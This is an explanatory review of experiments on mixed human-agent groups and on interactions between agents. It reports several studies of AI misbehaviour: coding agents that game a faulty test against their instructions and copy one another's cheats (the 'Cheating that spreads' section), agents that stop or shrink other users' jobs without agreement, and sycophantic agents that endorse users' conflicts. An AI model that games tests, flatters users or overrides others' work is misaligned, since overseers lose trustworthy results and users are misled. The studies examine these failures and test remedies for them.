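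Yan and colleagues' study had no neutral agents, so it can't show what an agent without a strong manner does. Going from one agent to two also replaces the other human, so the remaining person loses a possible ally and gains another critic. Only about 30 people did each task in each of the one-human conditions, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the number of agents. Because the statistical model let the effects differ between tasks, the figures in the table may describe one baseline task rather than the average of all three.

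Another reason to be careful with the discussion scores is that they presumably include the agents' own messages, since two trained raters judged the whole chat without knowing who was an agent. A supportive agent could therefore raise the score even if the people wrote exactly what they would have written without it. Psychological safety doesn't have this problem because it was measured from the people's own answers.

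People also did not consistently perform better where they felt safer. In the survival task, people who had talked with one other human and one contrarian agent improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. An unpleasant critic may make people reconsider their answers. But people with two supportive agents also improved more than those in all-human groups (by 0.62 standard deviations), while people with one supportive agent or two contrarian agents showed no clear advantage. Neither the number of agents nor their manner explains this pattern, and there was no reliable gain in the other two tasks.

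Georganta and Ulfert's designers worked with a human partner labelled as an AI, and the label lowered cognitive trust by about 0.4 standard deviations. Yan and colleagues' participants worked with AI partners that were not labelled as AI, and a contrarian manner in those partners lowered psychological safety by about twice as much. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that the way an agent talks can matter at least as much as knowing that it is an agent.

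### Equal numbers and agent majorities

When agents are visible, their number may matter more. Agrim Sachdeva studied this with teams that made retail advertisements from text, an image and a slide design. (People and agents also made advertisements in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025).) The teams ranged from all-human ones through evenly split ones to one human with three agents. Eller College of Management's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Team?*, an interview with Sachdeva from 2026, reports three main results:

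- People were more likely to see a split between humans and agents when there were equal numbers of each.
- People identified less with the team when agents outnumbered humans, and they were less satisfied with both the process and the result.
- The advertisements were equally good in all-human and agent-heavy teams.

A single visible agent in a mostly human team did not cause the same problems, but pairing one human with one agent did. Sachdeva suggests that people need at least one human peer to feel part of a team. This suggestion fits Georganta and Ulfert's findings, in which trust was lower in pairs but not in teams of three. It does not fit the lower identification in the teams that RC Trust describes.

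Lau and Murnighan's theory of faultlines would predict the split at equal numbers, since two camps of the same size are easier to notice than one camp and an outsider. Kanter expected nearly the reverse, with the most trouble around a lone token and less in a balanced group. Equal numbers also give a team of four the most human-agent pairs, so more chances for contact evidently don't stop people from seeing two camps. People may see a split without minding it, though. Identification fell when agents were the majority, so a perceived split and a weak sense of belonging could have different causes.

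Dislike of machines doesn't easily explain these results. If each agent made people a little unhappier, even one should do some harm, and a perceived split should keep growing as the proportion of agents rises, rather than appear when there are equal numbers of humans and agents. But a small effect of one agent would be easy to miss, and the interview doesn't include the number of participants or the size of any effect.

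Some of the dissatisfaction may also reflect how the work was done rather than prejudice. People in agent-heavy teams were less likely to feel that the team had worked hard together, and in a team with one person and three agents, most of the work probably did involve no human effort.

Sachdeva recommends keeping visible agents in the minority, or showing people a single agent that coordinates the others behind the scenes. A good experiment would have the same agents do the same work in two kinds of team, with all of them visible in one and only the coordinator visible in the other. If people identified more with the team when they saw a single agent, the cause would be the number of visible agents, since the agents' share of the work would be the same in both.

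### Do people lose trust when agents outnumber them?

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that teams with humans in the minority "can experience reduced trust and weaker shared knowledge", and that both are associated with worse performance. Hemmatian and colleagues rely on this claim to argue that too many agents harm a group. Gonzalez and colleagues collected no data of their own, so the strength of the claim depends on the quality of other researchers' experiments.

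Georganta and Ulfert's study of pairs and teams of three is the first work cited for the claim that a human minority lowers trust. But members presented as human were never in the minority in that study. They made up half of each pair and two thirds of each team of three, and even the "AI" members were people. Trust was lower only in the pairs. The study supports the idea that an AI label can lower trust, but not the claim about a human minority.

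The next two works in the reference list were both led by Beau Schelble, who also co-wrote Gonzalez and colleagues' paper. *Let's think together!* (2022) assessed shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams, so it is probably the real basis for the part about shared knowledge. The other (2025) is about how a teammate's role and the type of violation affect trust in high-risk tasks, not how the number of agents does.

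The inference from trust to performance is also indirect. Gonzalez and colleagues support it with research on how trust and performance are related in general, including a 2016 meta-analysis of trust in teams. That association doesn't show that a team will do worse after agents replace people, because the agents bring their own skills.

Three of the studies above did include teams with a human minority:

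| Study | Human minority | How people felt | How the team or its members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeese and colleagues | 1 human, 2 agents | Perceived team cognition 58% lower in mixed teams than in all-human ones | Mixed teams scored higher than all-human ones |
| Yan and colleagues, supportive agents | 1 human, 2 hidden agents | No significant change in psychological safety | People improved more in the survival task |
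| Yan and colleagues, contrarian agents | 1 human, 2 hidden agents | Lower psychological safety | No significant change |
| Sachdeva | 1 human, 3 agents | Lower identification and satisfaction | Equally good advertisements |

None of the studies found that teams with a human minority performed worse overall, and the emergency simulation suggests the opposite. That part of the claim looks wrong as a general rule, though it may hold for tasks that need close coordination, like the drone operations. The claim about weaker shared understanding has better support, but the 58% figure covers mixed teams with either one or two agents, so it doesn't show that shared understanding starts to weaken when people become the minority.

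The effects on trust are the least certain because the studies in the table measured perceived team cognition, psychological safety and identification, which are related to trust but aren't the same thing. Given Sachdeva's results, people probably feel less attached to a team when they can see that agents outnumber them. However, the experiment with the pins suggests that they might depend on those agents no less, even if their questionnaire ratings fell.

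## How dealing with agents changes the way people treat each other

An agent can affect how two people treat each other without taking part in their interaction. In the Nintendo study, for example, all-human teams did worse after a bot joined the other team on their screen. Suppose that Priya and Tom share an office with several agents. The agents could change how Priya treats Tom in at least four ways:

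- **Habit:** Priya gets used to ignoring requests from agents and starts to ignore Tom's too.
- **Norms:** Priya sees Tom refuse to help an agent and trusts him less, or decides that it doesn't matter.
- **Conversation:** An agent jokes about its own mistakes in meetings, and Priya and Tom talk more freely afterwards.
- **Lost occasions:** Priya and Tom used to take turns with the meeting room, but an agent now books it for them, so neither does the other a favour.

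### A human partner after a bot

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 4,171 American adults, on whether people's experience with one partner affects how they treat the next. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. All of these partners were scripted bots, so those described as human behaved exactly like those described as bots. Each partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Everyone then played ten more rounds with another participant.

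In two experiments, people cooperated less with partners labelled as bots, as in most experiments on labels. They also cooperated less with the next human they played. Playing a partner labelled as a bot multiplied their odds of cooperating with that human (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) by 0.48 in one experiment and 0.74 in the other. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would then cooperate 42% or 53% of the time.

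The smaller effect is more reliable. In the experiment with the larger effect, the researchers paired people who had just had the same kind of partner, so two people who had both played a defecting bot could make each other less cooperative. People who had played a "bot" were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. In the other experiment, the researchers paired people at random, and suspicion did not differ overall.

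What the earlier partner did also mattered. The table compares people's cooperation with the new human after each kind of partner and after one who chose at random:

| Earlier partner | Odds, same-condition pairs | Odds, random pairs | How long it lasted with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | × 3.11 | × 1.93 | Gone by about round 5 |
| Always cooperated | × 1.86 | × 1.60 | Gone by about round 3 |
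| Always defected | No clear difference at first | No clear difference at first | Lower cooperation from round 4 on |

These effects were about equally strong whether people thought the earlier partner was a bot or a human, so the effects of label and behaviour can be multiplied. With random pairs, people's odds of cooperating after playing with a tit-for-tat "bot" were about 1.4 times (0.74 × 1.93) those after playing with a randomly choosing "human". A reciprocating bot can apparently do less harm to cooperation than an erratic person, at least for the first few rounds, though a reciprocating person is better still.

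The effect of the label supports the attitude explanation, and the effect of the partner's strategy supports the behaviour explanation. Harrell and Traeger think the label works partly through empathy. In the experiment with random pairs, people reported less compassion for a partner they believed was a bot, and less effort to see its point of view. Adjusting for these answers moved the ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, removing about a third of the effect on a log scale. This is only weak evidence that empathy is a cause, because generally empathetic people may both report more empathy and cooperate more with everyone.

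The analysis adjusts for how much each person cooperated in the first ten rounds, so it probably leaves out some of the simplest kind of habit, where someone gets used to defecting against a bot and keeps defecting afterwards. The total effect of playing a "bot" could therefore be larger than the ratios suggest. Switching from a bot to a human may also have made the new partner seem harder to predict, since people who began with a "human" had no such switch.

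### Judging people by how they treat a bot

A person can also lose or gain trust because of how they treated a bot. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied this in five studies with 7,917 people. Their game has four roles:

- A helper has some money and can split it equally with a beneficiary, who has none, or keep it all.
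- A punisher sees this choice. If the helper keeps everything, the punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to make the helper lose half.
- A trustor learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenter triples the amount, and the player who receives it chooses how much to return.

Trustors were always human, but bots could fill the other roles. Trust here is a behavioural measure, the percentage of their money that trustors sent. The table shows how people treated human helpers, depending on who the beneficiary was:

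| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
| Trust in a helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in a helper who refused | 14% | 27% |
| Trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |

Trustors rewarded people who helped a bot almost as much as people who helped a human, and the five-point difference was not significant. The main difference was that they were more forgiving of people who refused to help a bot than of people who refused to help a human. But they still sent people who refused to help a bot less than half as much as people who helped one, so how someone treats a bot affects their reputation among humans.

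People who punished a refusal to help also gained less trust when the victim was a bot (5 points compared with 21). Makovi and colleagues suggest that these results reinforce each other. People have less reason to help a bot if helping earns them less trust and refusing is less likely to be punished, and they have less reason to punish a refusal if punishing earns them less trust too. In a group where people mostly have chances to help bots, it would be harder to tell which humans to trust.

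### What people think others approve of

Makovi and colleagues thought that trustors might be unsure whether the usual rules about helping applied to bots. They asked 1,075 people whether a helper should share, and rewarded them for accurately guessing what percentage of other participants would say so. The same people then said, with no money at stake, how much they would trust a helper who shared and one who refused. Another 1,439 people answered similar questions about punishers.

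People's extra trust in sharers was about 2.6 points higher for every ten additional points of agreement they expected. This held after adjusting for whether they themselves thought helpers should share and for what they thought helpers actually did. Expected agreement about punishment had a smaller effect, of about 1.1 points.

This doesn't explain most of the gap between human and bot beneficiaries. At 2.6 points for every ten points of expected agreement, people would have to expect about 70 points less agreement when the beneficiary is a bot to account for the whole 18-point gap. Guesses are a noisy measure of what people believe, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is, but probably not by that much.

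In two experiments, the researchers also told trustors that most people think helpers should share, but the results were inconsistent. When trustors from the original game returned about a year later, the message was associated with a rise from 44 to 55 points in the trust bots gained by sharing with humans, but with no clear difference for people who shared with bots. When the researchers instead assigned the message at random, it raised the trust people gained by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points, but made no clear difference for bots that shared.

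Both analyses included only people who believed the message. In the randomised experiment, this removed 22% of those who got the message and nobody from the comparison group. People who readily believe that most others favour helping bots may already favour it themselves, so the true effect could be smaller.

These results support the attitude explanation, although the attitude isn't dislike of machines. Someone with no opinion about bots could still excuse a colleague for ignoring one because they assume everyone else would.

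### A robot that admits mistakes

An agent that takes part in a group's conversation can affect everyone present. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) studied 153 people in 51 groups, each made up of three people and a small humanoid robot. The four players built railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds, and a round succeeded only if all four finished their routes. The researchers made each player, including the robot, fail twice.

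In some groups, the robot ended each round with a "vulnerable" comment, such as an apology for its mistake, a personal story or a joke. In others, it stated a neutral fact, such as the percentage of rounds completed, or said nothing.

People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds each, compared with 124 in groups with the neutral robot and 120 in groups with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between humans. In total, people talked to human teammates for 178 minutes in the vulnerable-robot groups and 83 minutes in the neutral groups, and to the robot for 24 minutes and 10 minutes. People in the vulnerable-robot groups also responded to each other more as the game went on than those in the neutral groups did, and they described their groups as more fun.

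Talking time was less equal with the silent robot than with either of the other robots. A robot that only recited statistics apparently made talking time more equal but did not lengthen the conversation.

Everyone could see that the robot was a robot, so the differences must have come from how it behaved. The vulnerable robot also told jokes and stories, so it isn't clear that admitting mistakes was the important part. Every group included a robot, so the experiment can't show whether mixed groups talk more than all-human ones. More talk also doesn't necessarily mean more trust or better work, and people found their groups no more supportive with the vulnerable robot.

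Friendly behaviour from a robot can also replace friendly behaviour between people. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (2020), each team had two human insiders, one human outsider and a robot that gave the outsider verbal support. The outsider spoke more, but the insiders less often said things like "yeah" or "right" to encourage the outsider to keep talking.

Private conversations with an agent can affect relationships too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a language-model agent that either endorsed whatever they had done or did not. People who talked to an endorsing agent were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or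 repair the relationship in other ways, yet they trusted the agent more. The endorsing agents mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects. However, the study measured only what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

### When people no longer need to take turns

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied a machine that solves a problem people would otherwise solve together. They had 150 pairs of people drive palm-sized robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned more by reaching the other end sooner. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything that round.

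In the game of chicken, suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and giving way deducts 4. Two drivers who both give way every time earn 6 each, while two who take turns average 8.

Now suppose that both cars steer themselves off the road at the last moment, losing 3 points each. Giving way always earns 6 points, while going straight earns 7 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if the other driver gives way. Going straight is therefore always better within a round. Taking turns would still average 8, but one driver would have to give way first and hope that the other gave way next time.

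Pairs drove ten rounds, and half of them could send two preset messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds that were part of a sequence of taking turns:

| Assistance in both cars | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to react but left the decision to them, and they gave way more often. Drivers with automatic steering drove faster, rarely sent messages and never took turns giving way. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found the same in an experiment with 240 people, whether the cars were real or virtual.

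Giving up turn-taking did not reduce drivers' earnings. Among pairs who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned 65 cents per round and those without assistance earned 56 cents. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than pairs who successfully took turns. But they were no more satisfied with each other, and drivers in general liked a partner better if the partner had given way to them.

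Incentives may not fully explain the drop in turn-taking. In cars with both systems, an automatic swerve left a driver worse off than giving way by hand, so taking turns was again the best strategy. Yet drivers who could send messages took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% without assistance. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis suggest that people stop seeing the road as a shared problem once a machine can prevent the crash. But each figure comes from only 15 pairs, and as few as four pairs could account for all 37 rounds behind the 24.7%.

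Attitudes to machines are an unlikely cause, because every driver knew that the other was a person. The steering system also isn't really a member of the group. The structure explanation fits this experiment best, although the machine changed the payoffs of each encounter rather than who met whom.

### How far the effects spread and how long they last

| Route | Who it can affect | Explanation it mainly supports | Longest test after the agent's part ended |
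|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | People who have just dealt with an agent | Attitude (label) and behaviour (strategy) | Ten rounds with a new partner |
| Norms | Anyone who learns how a person treated a bot | Attitude | None |
| Conversation | Everyone who hears the agent | Behaviour | None |
| Lost occasions | People whose shared problem a machine solves | Structure | Five rounds |

The mix of people and agents in a group affects how much each route matters. In a group of 20 with random pairing, 26% of a person's partners are agents if the group has 5 agents, and 79% are if it has 15. Suppose that only the most recent partner matters, and that people cooperate 60% of the time after meeting a person and 53% after meeting a bot. People would cooperate with each other about 58% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second. The whole drop would come from changed attitudes, but its size would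 depend on the share of agents. By contrast, a single talking robot can affect a whole team at once.

In the five-round test, 15 more pairs of drivers used automatic steering for five rounds and then drove without it. They did not give way significantly more often after the researchers switched it off. Another 15 pairs began without assistance, and their driving changed quickly once the automatic steering came on. This suggests that turn-taking is easier to lose than to recover, but 15 pairs could easily be too few to detect a partial recovery, and five rounds take only a few minutes.

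The longest trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days with people who played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in their reported relationships with family and friends. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more impact on their relationships, but they may have just been more likely to notice one. The trial also provides little evidence about selfish bots, because a companion chatbot gives people few reasons to retaliate.

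Yasseri and colleagues distinguish between people carrying a habit into their next encounter and a change in social norms, which also requires people to share the new expectation and reinforce it in each other. Harrell and Traeger's experiments show people carrying over a habit for about ten minutes. A change in norms would take much longer to detect, and researchers would have to follow the same people through repeated interactions with agents and with each other.

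## What agents do when they interact with other agents

In a route-choice room with 5 people and 15 agents, more than half of the possible pairs contain no human. People's attitudes to machines can't directly affect what happens in those pairs, so it must depend mostly on the agents' behaviour and the group's structure. Researchers have mainly studied agent-agent interaction in groups made up only of language-model agents.

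Agents interact faster than people, but a more important difference is that two copies of one language model that receive the same text have the same probability of giving each possible answer. Two colleagues who trained at the same school still have different memories and habits, so a tenth person adds more variety to a group than a tenth copy does.

### Copies that choose alike

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how this affects a group that has to divide itself between two servers. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight. All nine saw the same record, which showed that A was working again after a failure. They could not see each other's choices.

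Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A, so the groups finished about six jobs and left B idle. Each agent would also have done better by switching to B. If the other eight choose A, the ninth succeeds six times out of nine by choosing A and every time by choosing B. If each agent had independently chosen A 74% of the time, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

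The researchers then put a random number in each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones. The average number of jobs finished was:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

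Both conditions with numbers used the same agents and the same set of prompts, and differed only in which agents were grouped together. Sol chose A about equally often in both (160 and 158 times out of 216). When all the agents in a group had the same number, they tended to make the same choice, and some groups sent most of their requests to the smaller server. This effect therefore came from how the agents were grouped.

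The remedy didn't work for some models. Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A, whatever number it saw, and GPT-6 Luna almost always did. Choosing alike is harmless when there is room for everyone, and the loss disappeared for both models with six jobs instead of nine, or with one more round.

### Conventions without a leader

Having similar habits helps agents when their task is to agree. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game. In each interaction, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

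Groups of all four models settled on a single letter, although no agent was in charge and the agents earned no points for wider agreement. Three of the models took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a letter that had just matched (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). This means that a letter that gets slightly ahead by chance produces more matches, so more agents keep it and its lead grows.

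The groups also favoured particular letters, even when single agents did not. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half, so testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed the bias. The bias appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and the process that amplifies small leads then increased that share.

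### Larger groups are more predictable

In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with pairs of more sensitive words. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Four models had nearly identical individual tendencies on "her" and "his", but in groups two of them settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

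Chance matters less as groups grow. For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with recent history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with history i ends up with history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave history k, and the sum covers agents that enter it. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same result, which depends only on the model's probabilities. In the simulations, the result became certain at group sizes from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Small teams of agents might therefore adopt different conventions from one another, while very large teams would all adopt the same one.

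*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion influenced individual agents in groups of 20 to 500. This influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's convention. Among the agents, the share needed ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, which is a majority.

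The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group already used, since letters that the model's agents tend to drift towards are harder to displace. Llama 3.1 groups using the less favoured letter even abandoned it without any committed agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found similar variety across more models. Two models changed convention when 20% of agents were committed to the alternative, five needed 30% or more, and two never changed at any share tested. There is no general critical mass for agents, so the human figure of 25% is a poor guide to how secure their conventions are.

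Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming game shows much less than it seems to, because the models recognise a well-known coordination game and reproduce what they read about it in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, points out that when asked about the game, the models answered as if they had a single opponent. If each agent had followed the best strategy for a single-opponent game and kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. Memorised play also doesn't explain why a committed minority can overturn an established convention.

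The reply is convincing about group bias and tipping points, which depend on the order of events in each group. It doesn't show that the agents' habits, such as switching after a mismatch, are independent of training data. Whether all the agents share a habit matters more than its source for predicting what they will do in a mixed group.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned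 the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

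That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from live teammates on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the teammates and the agents that saw their work cheat more. In a fairer test, Vaid placed a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record. Cheating rose from 44% with no cheats in the record to 96% with one.

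Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. A note saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat an acceptance label as permission, while the code itself shows them how to pass a test that honest work can't pass. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore help more than labelling them, but Vaid didn't test this.

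The habit lasted only as long as the agent's memory of it. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Companies can therefore start a new conversation to interrupt this kind of spillover between tasks, which is easier than interrupting it in people.

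Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Cheating was somewhat more common in networks with random links (34%) than in clustered ones (26%), but there were too few networks to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

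These results depend on the problem and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In tests of other models, seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Warnings helped most when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

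### When no agent takes responsibility

A team of agents can do worse than its members would alone, even if no agent breaks a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, because treating just the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% and discharging the other 73 patients would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

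The agents had to give up one goal, and teams let more cases go untreated than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model performs when working alone, or in one kind of team, is apparently a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

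The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer in the team had to write one part of the software. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice.

A regression supports this account for the sepsis task. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. But another language model judged these behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have exaggerated their link to the results. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap consistently for only one model.

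The remedies give better evidence, because the researchers changed them deliberately:

| Change to the sepsis team | Gain over the ordinary team, in points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks. A higher safety score also meant a higher cost per patient, so the lead changed the team's priorities rather than just making it more competent.

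The single agent and the team members had the same training, so the gap must come from how the work was organised. Dividing the task changed what each agent treated as its job, and this change in behaviour produced the gap.

### One agent per user

Unlike members of a team, agents that act for different people may not share a goal. For example, two patients' agents may try to book the same appointment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a group in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios with simulated users in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

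Groups with one agent per user did worse in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other. The table gives results for two models in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one:

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
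|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent met this request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger groups. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took part in groups of four but only 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also frequently stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement, which Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, another agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the message reached that agent's context before it ordered in only 47–67% of cases.

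Simple remedies helped, but different ones worked in different tasks. Of the failed group orders rerun with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead agent take the final step made almost no difference to the orders, although a lead helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised success for separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%. The single agent reached 84%, but it had not received those instructions.

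The comparison changes several things at once, because a single agent sees every request together, has nobody to wait for and has no reason to favour one user. It does not show that people should always share an agent. Some of the failures came from unread messages and unclear instructions, which are easier to fix than a conflict of interests, and a user may reasonably prefer an agent that puts them first.

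### Whether agents treat humans and agents differently

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents show something like the machine penalty. Groups of five played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. In this part of the study, the agents could talk and elected a manager who could reward or punish them. The researchers told the agents that the other players were all human, all AI, a mixture, or of unknown type, but every player was an agent running the same model.

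Five of the six models cooperated between 96% and 100% of the time, whatever they believed about their partners. The sixth, Qwen Plus, cooperated 96.5% of the time with players it believed were human and 88.5% with players of unknown type. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that institutions affect agents' cooperation but beliefs about partners don't, and that their findings may well apply to teams of humans and AI.

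The evidence for this is weak. Cooperation was already close to its maximum, which left little room for a label to raise it, and the manager's power to punish gave agents a reason to contribute whoever their partners were. The measure also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave 20 tokens to "humans" and 1 to "agents" would have scored as equally cooperative with both. Each condition had only a few trials. A better test would remove the manager and compare the number of tokens given. Without a manager or communication, Grok 3 cooperated only 16% of the time and DeepSeek V3 64%, so there would have been room for a label to change how often they cooperated.

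The same study has more convincing evidence that the mix of models matters. Groups of Qwen agents contributed nothing when they had no manager and couldn't communicate. When Qwen was grouped with four Claude agents and they could communicate, still without a manager, the group cooperated 99.5% of the time. In groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

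### What may carry over to groups with people

Researchers have tested one of these patterns, agents' tendency to respond alike, in groups that include people, both in the route-choice rooms and in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. The human-agent pairs that Jones and colleagues studied also show that agents that succeed with each other don't necessarily succeed with people, so people may find it hard to use a convention that agents reach among themselves.

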